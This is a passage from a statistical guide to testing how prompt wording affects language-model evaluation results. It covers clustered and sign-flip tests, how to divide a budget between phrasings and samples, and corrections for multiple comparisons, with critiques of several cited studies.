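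The simplest remedy for clusters of equal size is to average each cluster and run a t-test on the averages. The test divides by the number of clusters minus one when estimating the variance, and raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.78 for five clusters or 2.09 for 20. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a guideline from the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that the uncorrected method needs about 50 clusters. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, neither ordinary nor clustered intervals had the stated coverage on small clustered datasets.

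A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters has the same weakness. In Qiu's experiments, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench tasks from a single project, they never contained it, because there was only one cluster to resample. Qiu got better coverage by estimating the correlation from separate pilot questions and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. An analyst with only a few phrasings could similarly use earlier data on how much wording affects the same model on similar questions.

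### Many simulated people, few phrasings

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how badly a test can fail when it ignores shared phrasings. They study surveys in which a model takes on many personas, each with an age, job and income. For each persona, the model receives several paraphrases of a customer's remark about wanting sneakers or boots, and answers whether the persona would buy the product.

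Helm and Priebe measured false positives by splitting 50 paraphrases of the sneaker remark into two halves and comparing the halves as if they were different products. The sign test counts how many personas' answers favor each half and compares the counts with what coin tosses would produce. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. They report false-positive rates above 80% for these tests at a nominal 5% level. In their breakdown by model, which covers up to 50 personas, the sign test's rates are lower, at most 72% with 50 personas and at most 32% with ten.

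All the personas read the same few paraphrases. If one half happens to have more tempting wordings, most personas lean towards it together, but the test treats them as independent. Adding personas therefore makes the problem worse. Going from five paraphrases to ten made little overall difference, because it reduces the shared lean and each persona's own variation in the same proportion.

The statistical model that Helm and Priebe print does not produce this problem. For persona $i$ and paraphrase $j$, it gives the log-odds of "yes" as

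$$\text{A: } a_i+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \text{B: } a_i+\beta+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the persona's general inclination, $u_j$ is the paraphrase's effect on everyone, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is its extra effect on that persona, and $\beta$ is the difference between the messages. If $\beta=0$, the chances of "yes" under A and B are identical, so only independent sampling noise remains and the sign test is valid. To inflate the false-positive rate, the two messages need separate paraphrase effects, $u_j^A$ and $u_j^B$. The split-half experiment has them, because the two halves contain different paraphrases, so its results stand even though the printed proof does not.

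Their alternative is a sign-flip test over phrasings. The analyst

1. pairs each phrasing of message A with one of message B;
2. averages the difference in "yes" rates over all personas and samples, which gives one number per pair;
3. takes the mean of these numbers as the test statistic;
4. flips the signs of the numbers in every possible way and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

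With six pairs that all favour B, only two of the 64 sign patterns are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.031. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the test cannot be significant at the 5% level. This contradicts Helm and Priebe's claim that the power approaches 100% as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of phrasings.

It also conflicts with their results for five phrasings, where power reaches 67% and the false-positive rate reaches 7%. An exact test would give zero for both. They used random sign flips, but this could explain such high power only if there were very few flips. Their software may instead have failed to count exact ties, which would turn a p-value of 0.0625 into zero.

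Sign flips make sense when the phrasings pair naturally, such as when both messages appear in the same template. A paraphrase about sneakers has no natural partner among the paraphrases about boots, so the analyst can instead shuffle whole phrasings between the messages. Five phrasings of each message can be divided in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With four of each, it is 0.029.

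Software can run the sign-flip test if the analyst enters one difference per phrasing pair. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library that goes through every sign pattern for up to 12 differences. Entering one difference per persona would repeat the original error. Averaging over personas also limits the conclusion to those personas, whereas a model with effects for both phrasings and personas can generalize to other personas.

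### Shifts that cancel across questions

Clustered standard errors and sign flips both concern the average shift, so they too miss opposite shifts that cancel. Chataigner and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. On eight subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, only three of 63 tests had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce if no average had shifted. On their benchmark of social stereotypes, 26 of 63 did. (The tests overlap, because some pool several types of paraphrase.)

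Chataigner and colleagues point out that a non-significant result does not mean a model is insensitive to paraphrasing, because its answers may change in both directions and the changes may cancel out. For one model on MMLU, switching between active and passive voice cut accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12% in relative terms, while substituting synonyms raised accuracy in econometrics by 5.6%. But results for single subjects are noisy because the subsets are small, and the t-tests cannot distinguish cancelling shifts from no shifts.

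A test that ignores direction can. The analyst draws several samples of both phrasings of each question, calculates Pearson's statistic $X_i^2$ for each question separately, and adds the results:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{Q}X_i^2.$$

Squaring removes the direction, so shifts in opposite directions both increase the sum. The null hypothesis is that none of the $Q$ questions has a shift. If it is true and the expected counts are large enough, $S$ for yes/no answers approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $Q$ degrees of freedom. With smaller counts, the analyst can repeatedly shuffle the phrasing labels within each question and recompute $S$ after each shuffle.

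Suppose there are 40 questions, with 50 samples of each phrasing. Rewording raises the chance of "yes" from 65% to 75% on half the questions and lowers it from 75% to 65% on the other half. The average shift is zero, and a test of any one question has only about 19% power. But $S$ averages about 88, well above the 5% cutoff of 55.8, and the combined test has about 97% power.

This test needs repeated samples because, with one answer to each phrasing, swapping the two labels never changes $X_i^2$, so shuffling can't detect an effect of rewording. For free text, the analyst can run a permutation test on each question and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which compares $-2\sum\ln p_i$ with a chi-square distribution with $2Q$ degrees of freedom.

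The analyst can estimate the typical size of the shifts by calculating the unbiased squared distance for each question, halving it because "yes" and "no" contribute equally, averaging the results, and taking the square root. In the example with 40 questions, the average is 0.01, so the typical shift is 10 percentage points.

A significant sum shows that at least one question shifted, but not which ones or how many. It is also a poor way to detect a single large shift among many questions. If one of 1,000 questions moves from 20% to 80% "yes", with 50 samples of each phrasing, it adds about 35 to the sum, which must exceed its expected value by 75 to be significant. That question's p-value would be around two in a billion, so testing each question separately, with a correction for the number of tests, would almost certainly find the shift.

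## Dividing a budget between phrasings and samples

An analyst who can afford 1,000 calls could send one phrasing 1,000 times, send 1,000 phrasings once each, or choose something in between. The best split depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. With $m$ phrasings drawn at random and $r$ samples of each, the variance of the overall "yes" rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}.$$

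This is the design-effect formula split into two terms. The variance between phrasings, written $\tau^2$ in that formula, is $\sigma_b^2$ here, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of single answers to one phrasing. If the mean "yes" rate is 70% and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.1, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.021 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.189.

For a fixed number of calls, $mr$ is constant, so the second term is the same for every split, while the first term shrinks with each added phrasing. To estimate the average answer, the analyst should therefore use as many phrasings as possible and sample each one once. With 1,000 calls, the standard error is 14.6 percentage points for one phrasing sampled 1,000 times, 3.5 for 20 phrasings sampled 50 times each, and 1.4 for 1,000 phrasings sampled once each. The analyst can't detect the larger error from the answers to a single phrasing because, as *The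 Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes, measuring the variance due to phrasing requires sampling different prompts.

### When a phrasing costs more than a sample

Someone has to write each phrasing and check that it keeps the meaning. If a phrasing costs $c_p$ and a sample costs $c_s$, the total cost is $C=m(c_p+rc_s)$. Solving for $m$ and substituting it into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{C}\,(c_p+rc_s)\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{r}\right).$$

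Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $r$. One, $rc_s\sigma_b^2$, grows with $r$, and the other, $c_p\sigma_w^2/r$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_s}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Suppose a phrasing costs $1 and a sample costs one cent. The cost ratio is 100 and the variance ratio is 0.189/0.021 = 9, so the best number of samples per phrasing, $r$, is √900, or 30. A budget of $100 then pays for 76 phrasings with 30 samples each, and the standard error is 1.9 points. With one sample each, the budget would pay for 99 phrasings, but the standard error would be 4.6 points. Either 10 or 100 samples per phrasing would give about 2.1 points, so the exact number matters little. If phrasings are so cheap that the formula gives less than 1, the analyst uses one sample each.

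### Measuring differences between phrasings

One sample per phrasing can't show how much phrasings differ. If 700 of 1,000 phrasings get a "yes", every phrasing may have a 70% chance of "yes", or 700 may always get "yes" and the other 300 may always get "no".

With several samples per phrasing, the analyst can estimate the sampling noise and subtract it. For a fixed number of calls, the standard error of the estimated $\sigma_b^2$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt r\,(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/r)$, which is smallest at

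$$r=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation. That is 9 samples per phrasing at a correlation of 0.1, and about 80 at 0.012. This approximation assumes that there are many phrasings, that their observed rates follow a bell curve, and that $\sigma_w^2$ is known. Estimating $\sigma_w^2$ from the same data raises the optimum by one.

A test of one named pair of phrasings, such as A against B, needs no others, so the analyst should split the calls equally between them. The table compares splits of 1,000 calls for all three goals, assuming a mean "yes" rate of 70% and a correlation of 0.1.

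| Phrasings × samples | Standard error of the average, in points | Standard error of the estimated $\sigma_b^2$, as a share of its true value | Shift between two named phrasings detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 | No estimate possible | None |
| 500 × 2 | 1.5 | 45% | None |
| 100 × 10 | 2.0 | 27% | About 60 points |
| 20 × 50 | 3.5 | 38% | About 25 points |
| 2 × 500 | 10.3 | 144% | About 8 points |

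Finding the best of many prompts also takes many answers per prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that even with 200 test questions per prompt, the prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of repeated evaluations.

### Estimating the two variances in a pilot

The allocation formulas require variances that the analyst doesn't yet know. A pilot can estimate them. The analyst

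1. draws phrasings at random from the collection that the main study will use, for example 20, and samples each one ten times at the planned settings;
2. calculates each phrasing's "yes" rate, $\hat p_j$;
3. estimates $\sigma_w^2$ by averaging $\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)$ over the phrasings and multiplying by $r/(r-1)$;
4. calculates the variance of the $\hat p_j$, dividing by $m-1$, and subtracts $\hat\sigma_w^2/r$ to estimate $\sigma_b^2$;
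5. puts both estimates into the formula for the study's goal.

Suppose the variance of the 20 observed rates is 0.040 and the estimate of $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.19. With 10 samples per phrasing, the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ is then 0.040 − 0.19/10 = 0.021. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 0.040, almost twice as large.

This pilot uses 200 calls, yet the 95% confidence interval for the ratio $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ still runs from about 3 to 59. At the prices above, the best $r$ could be anywhere from 17 to 77. Choosing $r = 30$ would raise the standard error by only about 2% if the best $r$ were 17 and 11% if it were 77, because the best $r$ grows with the square root of the ratio and the standard error changes little near its minimum.

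The expected precision of the main study is more sensitive to such errors. If the true $\sigma_b^2$ were 0.042, the design with 76 phrasings would have a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 1.9, and getting back to 1.9 would take about 75% more phrasings. Very small pilots can also fail to detect the variation between phrasings. With five phrasings and ten samples of each, the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ would be zero or negative about a quarter of the time, even if the true correlation were 0.1. After a very small pilot, planning with the upper end of the confidence interval for $\sigma_b^2$ is safer.

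A pilot should score the same outcome as the main study. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36.4% of the variance in the originality of answers to the prompt and 10.6% to repeated sampling. For fluency, the shares were 4.2% and 33.7%. The ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance was therefore about 0.3 for one outcome and 8 for the other. (The prompts included different strategies, such as assigning a persona, so these figures don't describe paraphrases.)

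One unusual condition can also dominate the variance estimates. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, collected in eight languages from three providers with 15 prompts. Its statistical model used crossed random effects, estimating separate variances for overlapping groups such as brands and languages. Language accounted for 26.5% of the fitted variance, but only 5.1% when Żatuchin left out English. Total variance also fell by 65%, so the variance due to language fell about fifteenfold.

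The scoring may be the cause. A classifier fine-tuned on tweets rated the answers, and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented fine-tuning data. The 15 prompts also set different tasks, so the variance between them does not measure sensitivity to paraphrasing. In a revision of the July paper, Żatuchin withdrew the tables on reliability and on dividing calls between prompts and repeats.

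### Twenty phrasings with five samples, or five with twenty

Helm and Priebe compared these two designs in their survey of simulated shoppers, using a sign-flip test to detect a preference between sneakers and boots. The table shows the power they report with 50 personas.

| Model | 5 phrasings × 5 samples | 5 phrasings × 20 samples | 20 phrasings × 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
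| Mistral 14B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

Quadrupling the samples barely raised power, while quadrupling the phrasings raised it sharply for most models. This fits the variance formula, because each phrasing already had 250 answers (five samples for each of 50 personas), which left little sampling noise to remove.

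The size of the gain is less certain. An exact sign-flip test can't reach significance with only five pairs, so part of the difference may come from the test rather than the allocation. Comparing ten phrasings of ten samples each with 20 phrasings of five samples each would have avoided this problem. Helm and Priebe also had only 25 boot phrasings and drew repeated subsets from them. Any two subsets of 20 share at least 15 phrasings, so the repetitions tend to agree more than they would with fresh phrasings, which pushes the measured power towards 0 or 1.

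### How many prompt variants are enough

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompt variants are needed to measure a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. They run a reference model on 100 variants and treat its average accuracy as the true value. For each smaller $n$, they calculate how far averages over subsets of $n$ variants fall from that value. They then choose the smallest $n$ that keeps the error within one percentage point. They describe this as 90% confidence, but their formula uses the 95th percentile of the errors, which is slightly stricter.

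No single number of variants was enough for all models and benchmarks. On each of three benchmarks, the variance of accuracy across variants differed more than tenfold among five models. The ordinary formula gives about 12 variants at a variance of 0.0003 (1.96² × 0.0003/0.01²) and about 196 at 0.0051, the largest reported value. The paper's procedure can't return more than 100, because a subset containing all 100 reference variants has no error by definition. At a variance of 0.0051 it would return about 66, which is far too few. The reference set should therefore be several times larger than the number of variants the procedure returns.

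A cheap model may help in planning how many variants to use with a larger one. On the benchmarks tested, Llama-3.1-8B needed more variants than Llama-3.3-70B, so the number needed for the smaller model was a safe upper bound for the larger one. This result comes from only one pair of models in the same family, and the tenfold differences among the five models are a reason for caution with any other pair.

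These variances include the effects of more than wording. Lior and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options, their labels and the separators between them. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, they changed the worked examples in the prompt and which questions they asked. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 1, so its results also include sampling noise.

### Adding questions to the budget

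A benchmark study has to divide its calls among questions as well. In a crossed design with $m$ templates and $Q$ questions, the variance of average accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{qb}^2}{Qm}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Qmr},$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_{qb}^2$ reflects templates that help on some questions and hurt on others. One sample per combination is again best for estimating the average. With $N$ calls and $r=1$, the last two terms are constant, and the best number of questions is $Q=\sqrt{N\sigma_q^2/\sigma_b^2}$.

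Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions and 3 points across templates. With 10,000 calls, the best design is 1,000 questions, each asked under ten templates. The first two terms then give a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 3.0 points for 10,000 questions under one template.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses a fuller version of this formula to project a design's error before anyone runs it. On 200 MMLU questions, a design that repeated each call three times under one prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design chosen by projection. The chosen design used all the available questions before adding prompt variants, because questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average. A design with one prompt and no repeats stopped improving when it ran out of questions, and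 at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the chosen design.

The study also projected the standard error of larger designs for a safety benchmark in which model judges rated 141 responses. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the gain would come from adding judges, since prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance.

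### Near-copies and changed meanings

All these formulas treat phrasings as independent draws from the wordings the claim covers. A model can write 1,000 paraphrases in minutes, but many may be almost the same. Helm and Priebe used a model to write and check 50 phrasings about sneakers. The list includes "I'm considering buying sneakers", "I'm considering buying a pair of sneakers" and "I'm considering purchasing a pair of sneakers".

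Suppose 100 phrasings consist of 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model treats the phrasings in a group identically. With ten samples of each phrasing, the standard error is 3.5 points, the same as for 20 phrasings with 50 samples each. An analyst who treated the 100 phrasings as independent would report about 2.0 points. Treating each group of near-copies as one cluster corrects this error. If all the paraphrases stay close to the original, the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ will also be too low, and regrouping can't correct that.

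Paraphrases that change the meaning have the opposite effect. In the same sneaker list, one phrasing has a customer asking whether a shop has sneakers available, and another has a customer who wants running shoes. Suppose 18 of 20 phrasings have a "yes" rate of 70%, while two accidentally ask something else and have a rate of 20%. The variance between phrasings is then 0.0225 and the intra-cluster correlation is about 0.1, although the 18 correct phrasings don't differ at all. The formulas would then give a larger number of phrasings, and if a tenth of the added ones were also wrong, the study would precisely estimate a rate of 65% when the correct rate is 70%.

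A broken answer format can distort the variance estimate even more. In the MMLU experiment, a fifth prompt variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which audits small models using five prompt variants, excludes its format-change variant from the measured spread for a similar reason.

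The analyst should set the rules for excluding phrasings in advance and have someone check the phrasings without seeing their "yes" rates. Removing phrasings because their rates look unusual would also remove real effects of wording and make the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ too low.

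## Correcting for many comparisons

Ten phrasings of a question form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 200 questions takes 9,000 tests. If wording has no effect on any question, about 450 of those tests will be false positives at the 5% level (fewer with a conservative test such as Fisher's). *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same calculation for 60 tests, which produce three false positives on average.

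Picking the largest difference is also multiple testing, even if the analyst then runs only one test. Suppose ten phrasings all have a 70% chance of "yes" and each gets 50 samples. The highest and lowest "yes" counts will differ by ten or more in about 54% of experiments. A result of 30 against 40 has a p-value of 0.035 if those were the only two phrasings tested, but it is no evidence of a shift if they were the highest and lowest of ten.

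In their study of assigned roles, Rauba and colleagues tested eight roles on nine models and marked 18 of the 72 results as significant at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 3.6 significant results, so most of the 18 are probably real, but we can't tell which from the table. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% threshold by 72, lowering it to about 0.0007. Only two of the 18 results have p-values below 0.001, so at most two would remain significant.

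### Two error rates

A family is the set of tests that an analyst corrects together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. For 45 independent tests at the 5% level, the rate would be 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵).

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict target. If $V$ of the $R$ significant results are false positives, the false discovery rate is

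$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],$$

where the fraction counts as zero if nothing is significant.

To claim that a particular pair of phrasings differs, the analyst should control the family-wise error rate, because a single false positive could be that pair. The false discovery rate suits claims about how common shifts are. If 60 of 200 questions are significant at a false discovery rate of 5%, about three may be false positives, so wording affects roughly 57 questions or more. The true number may be much higher, because tests with low power miss many shifts.

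The 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole study. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, claims that this control guarantees that at most about 5% of the results declared significant are expected to be false. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no method can guarantee this when at least one result is significant, because if no real effects exist, every significant result is false.

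### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an analyst compares phrasings A and B on eight questions and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.

- The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/8.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts from the largest. It compares the $i$-th smallest with 0.05 × $i$/8 until one passes, and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant.

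| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
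| Significant results | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg method counts the fourth p-value as significant, although it is above its own limit, because the fifth is within its limit. Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate. Holm never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simpler planning.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the analyst can compare directly with 0.05. For $m$ tests, Holm's method multiplies the $i$-th smallest p-value by $m-i+1$, then raises any result below the previous adjusted p-value to match it, so ties are common. When Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, and the other five had 0.0036.

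Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their method with 15 comparisons of two treatments for heart attacks. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.0133, so they conclude that the data support the claim about mortality. However, mortality had the largest p-value of the four significant results. Results near the cutoff are more likely to be false than those with the smallest p-values, so a claim about mortality alone needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

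### Pairs that share a phrasing

The comparisons of phrasing A with B and A with C both use A's answers. If A gets unusually few "yes" answers by chance, it may look different from several other phrasings at once. False positives are therefore concentrated in fewer experiments than they would be if the comparisons were independent. For the 45 pairs among ten phrasings, the family-wise error rate without correction is about 63%, compared with 90% for 45 independent comparisons.

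The Bonferroni and Holm corrections work under any dependence between the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their method works for independent tests, and *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, when a comparison has no real effect, a larger test statistic for it must never make large statistics for the other comparisons less likely. The paper's examples include comparing many treatments with a single control, which is like comparing many phrasings with one reference. The proof doesn't cover comparing all pairs among ten phrasings, because if B's "yes" rate is too high by chance, B minus A rises while C minus B falls.

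Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version that works under any dependence. It replaces the 5% with

$$\frac{0.05}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1m}.$$

The divisor is 2.7 for eight tests, 4.4 for 45 and 9.7 for 9,000. On the list of eight p-values, this version gives one significant result, while Holm's method gives two even though it controls a stricter error rate. With 45 tests, the Benjamini–Yekutieli limits are higher than Holm's only from the fifth-smallest p-value onward. The divisor protects against a worst case that rarely occurs in practice, so many analysts use the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method for pairs too, without a formal guarantee.

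A permutation test of the largest statistic measures the dependence instead of assuming the worst. With ten phrasings and 50 answers to each, the analyst

1. calculates the gap in "yes" rates for each of the 45 pairs;
2. shuffles the phrasing labels among all 500 answers and records only the largest gap;
3. repeats the shuffle several thousand times;
4. calculates each pair's corrected p-value by counting how often the largest shuffled gap is at least as large as that pair's real gap, with the usual 1 added to both numbers.

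If 70% of the pooled answers are "yes", a pair of phrasings needs a gap of about 15 answers to be significant, compared with about ten if it were the only pair. For all pairs among ten phrasings, this method needs only about 5% fewer samples than Bonferroni. It saves much more when the tests are nearly the same, such as when an analyst scores one set of answers with five similar metrics.

Shuffling answers across all ten phrasings assumes that every phrasing has the same answer distribution. If most phrasings almost always get "yes" but two get it about half the time, the pooled answers vary less than the answers to those two, and the test may understate the noise in the gap between them. Dividing each gap by its own standard error reduces this problem.

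### Running fewer tests

An analyst can avoid much of the correction by running fewer tests. For example, testing all ten phrasings of each question jointly before comparing any pairs reduces 9,000 tests to 200. If a joint test is significant, comparing its pairs still requires a correction. Suppose one phrasing has a large shift and the other nine have identical distributions. The joint test will almost always be significant, and uncorrected pair tests will then report at least one false difference among the nine in about 57% of experiments. The level for the pairs must also be lowered because the analyst has selected the questions with small p-values. If 20 of the 200 questions pass, the level for the pairs within each should be 5% × 20/200, or 0.5%.

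**A single reference phrasing.** Comparing nine phrasings with one reference takes nine tests per question, instead of the 45 needed to compare all ten with each other. The reference appears in every comparison, so it is worth sampling about three times as often as each of the others. But this design can miss large differences between the other phrasings. If one raises the "yes" rate by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, they differ by 20 points, but the tests may not detect either one's difference from the reference. If the reference is unusual, all nine other phrasings may appear to have shifted.

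Summing Pearson's statistics across all questions gives a single test, so it needs no correction, but it can't identify the questions whose answers shifted.

The analyst can test the comparisons in a **fixed order**, ranking them by importance in advance and testing each at the full 5% level until one is not significant. This controls the family-wise error rate without lowering the level for each test. But a non-significant result near the top rules out every claim below it, however small the remaining p-values are.

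### The cost in samples

Each test needs more samples at a stricter significance level. The usual sample-size formula applies, with a larger value in place of 1.96. The table shows how many samples are needed to detect a difference between 60% and 80% "yes" after a Bonferroni correction.

| Tests in the family | Level for each test | Samples per phrasing for 80% power | Power with 50 samples per phrasing |
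|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 79 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.0056 | 131 | 30% |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 168 | 15% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 203 | 8% |
| 9,000 | 0.0000056 | 290 | 1% |

The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests, so Rauba and colleagues suggest drawing more samples to restore the power lost to correction. But 50 samples per phrasing, which give fair power for a single test, give almost none after correcting for 9,000 tests.

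With Benjamini–Hochberg, the number of samples needed depends on how common real shifts are. If a fifth of the 9,000 pairs shift from 60% to 80% and the rest don't shift, 80% power requires about 121 samples per phrasing. If only 1% of the pairs shift, it requires about 191.

Correction makes non-significant results more common, but it doesn't make them better evidence that nothing changed. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrected 16 tests together, including controls where the researchers expected no effect. Holm's correction reduced the number of significant tests from seven to six. No control was significantly positive after correction, but the paper notes that this does not show that the controls had no effect.

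Claims of equivalence can need less correction. Choi and colleagues corrected their equivalence tests for 12 models. This protects a claim about any single model, but a claim that all 12 are equivalent doesn't need it. If some model isn't equivalent, that model's own test would have to give a false positive for all 12 to pass. Choi and colleagues didn't correct their McNemar tests, four of which were significant. Under Holm's method over 12 tests, none of the four would remain significant unless the smallest p-value was at most 0.0042.

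### Permutations and exact tests at very small levels

For 9,000 tests, the Bonferroni level is 0.05/9,000, or 1 in 180,000. The smallest p-value a permutation test can give is $1/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of shuffles, so each test needs at least 179,999 shuffles and the whole study needs about 1.6 billion. Even then, a test is significant only if no shuffle matches or exceeds the real result. In Chandrahas's comparison of 36 pairs, the adjusted p-value of 0.0036 equals 36 × 1/10,000, the lowest value possible with 9,999 shuffles. Testing the largest statistic across all comparisons avoids this problem. A few thousand shuffles are enough, because each one is applied to all 9,000 comparisons together.

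With too few samples, a permutation test can't reach the corrected significance level, however many shuffles it uses. Ten answers to each of two phrasings can be divided in 184,756 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. That is above the Bonferroni level for 9,000 tests, so the difference would not be significant even if the model answered "yes" all ten times to one phrasing and never to the other.

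The same limit affects comparisons of prompts on a few items. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four types of translation prompt on 12 matched pairs of scores. Two types beat the basic prompt on every pair, which gives the lowest possible p-value, 0.0005, or 0.0045 after Holm's correction over nine contrasts. With 103 contrasts, even a type that won on every pair would not have been significant at the 0.05 level. More seriously, these p-values ignore clustering, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. The 12 pairs appear to come from only four articles, each translated with prompts in three languages. If the articles are the clusters, a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.125.

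Exact tests on counts lose further power. Suppose 200 questions each get 50 samples per phrasing. Under Bonferroni, Fisher's test can reach significance on a question only if the rarer answer occurs at least 12 times among its 100 samples. A question with 97 "yes" answers and three "no" answers can't produce a false positive, but it still counts as one of the 200 tests and makes the significance threshold stricter for the others. Tarone's method leaves such tests out of the count. It identifies them from each question's total "yes" and "no" counts, without using how the answers divide between the phrasings.

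### Which tests belong in the family

The family should contain every test that could have supported the claim. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 408 comparisons jointly in its main analysis, but in another analysis it corrects each model's 22 comparisons separately. If only one p-value is small, it has to be below 0.00012 to be significant in the first case and 0.0023 in the second. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate within separate families also controls it overall, provided the families are large and don't consist only of true null hypotheses. That condition may fail for wording effects. If 200 questions each form a family of 45 pairs of wordings and wording never matters, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% within each question still allows about ten questions to produce false discoveries.

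*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used different corrections for its main and exploratory claims. It measured how much less often 25 model judges repeated a verdict when the instruction was reworded than when it stayed the same. For the four main claims, one per task, it used Holm's method and found that the repeat rate fell by more than 2 points on two tasks, rating the coherence of summaries and checking facts. For the exploratory claims, which covered 87 combinations of judge and task, it used Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. Of these, 68 were significant, so about seven may be false positives.

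They also describe 36 of the 87 combinations as uninformative because the estimated effect was smaller than the smallest effect their test could detect with 80% power. But 68 of the 87 results were significant, so at least 17 of those 36 must have been, and "uninformative" is the wrong word for those. An estimate below that threshold can still be significant, although it is then more likely to exaggerate the true effect.

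Tests that a paper leaves out also count toward the number of comparisons. An analyst who tries five paraphrases, three similarity scores and four subsets of questions has 60 possible tests. If these were independent and wording had no effect, at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level 95% of the time. Reporting only that test, with its uncorrected p-value, hides the other 59. Chandrahas's software therefore corrects for all the pairs it compares, including those the user doesn't plan to report.

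The timing of the correction plan also matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed their main measure before the full experiment, but wrote their correction plan about 70 minutes after saving the first judge's complete results. They disclose this and don't call the plan preregistered.

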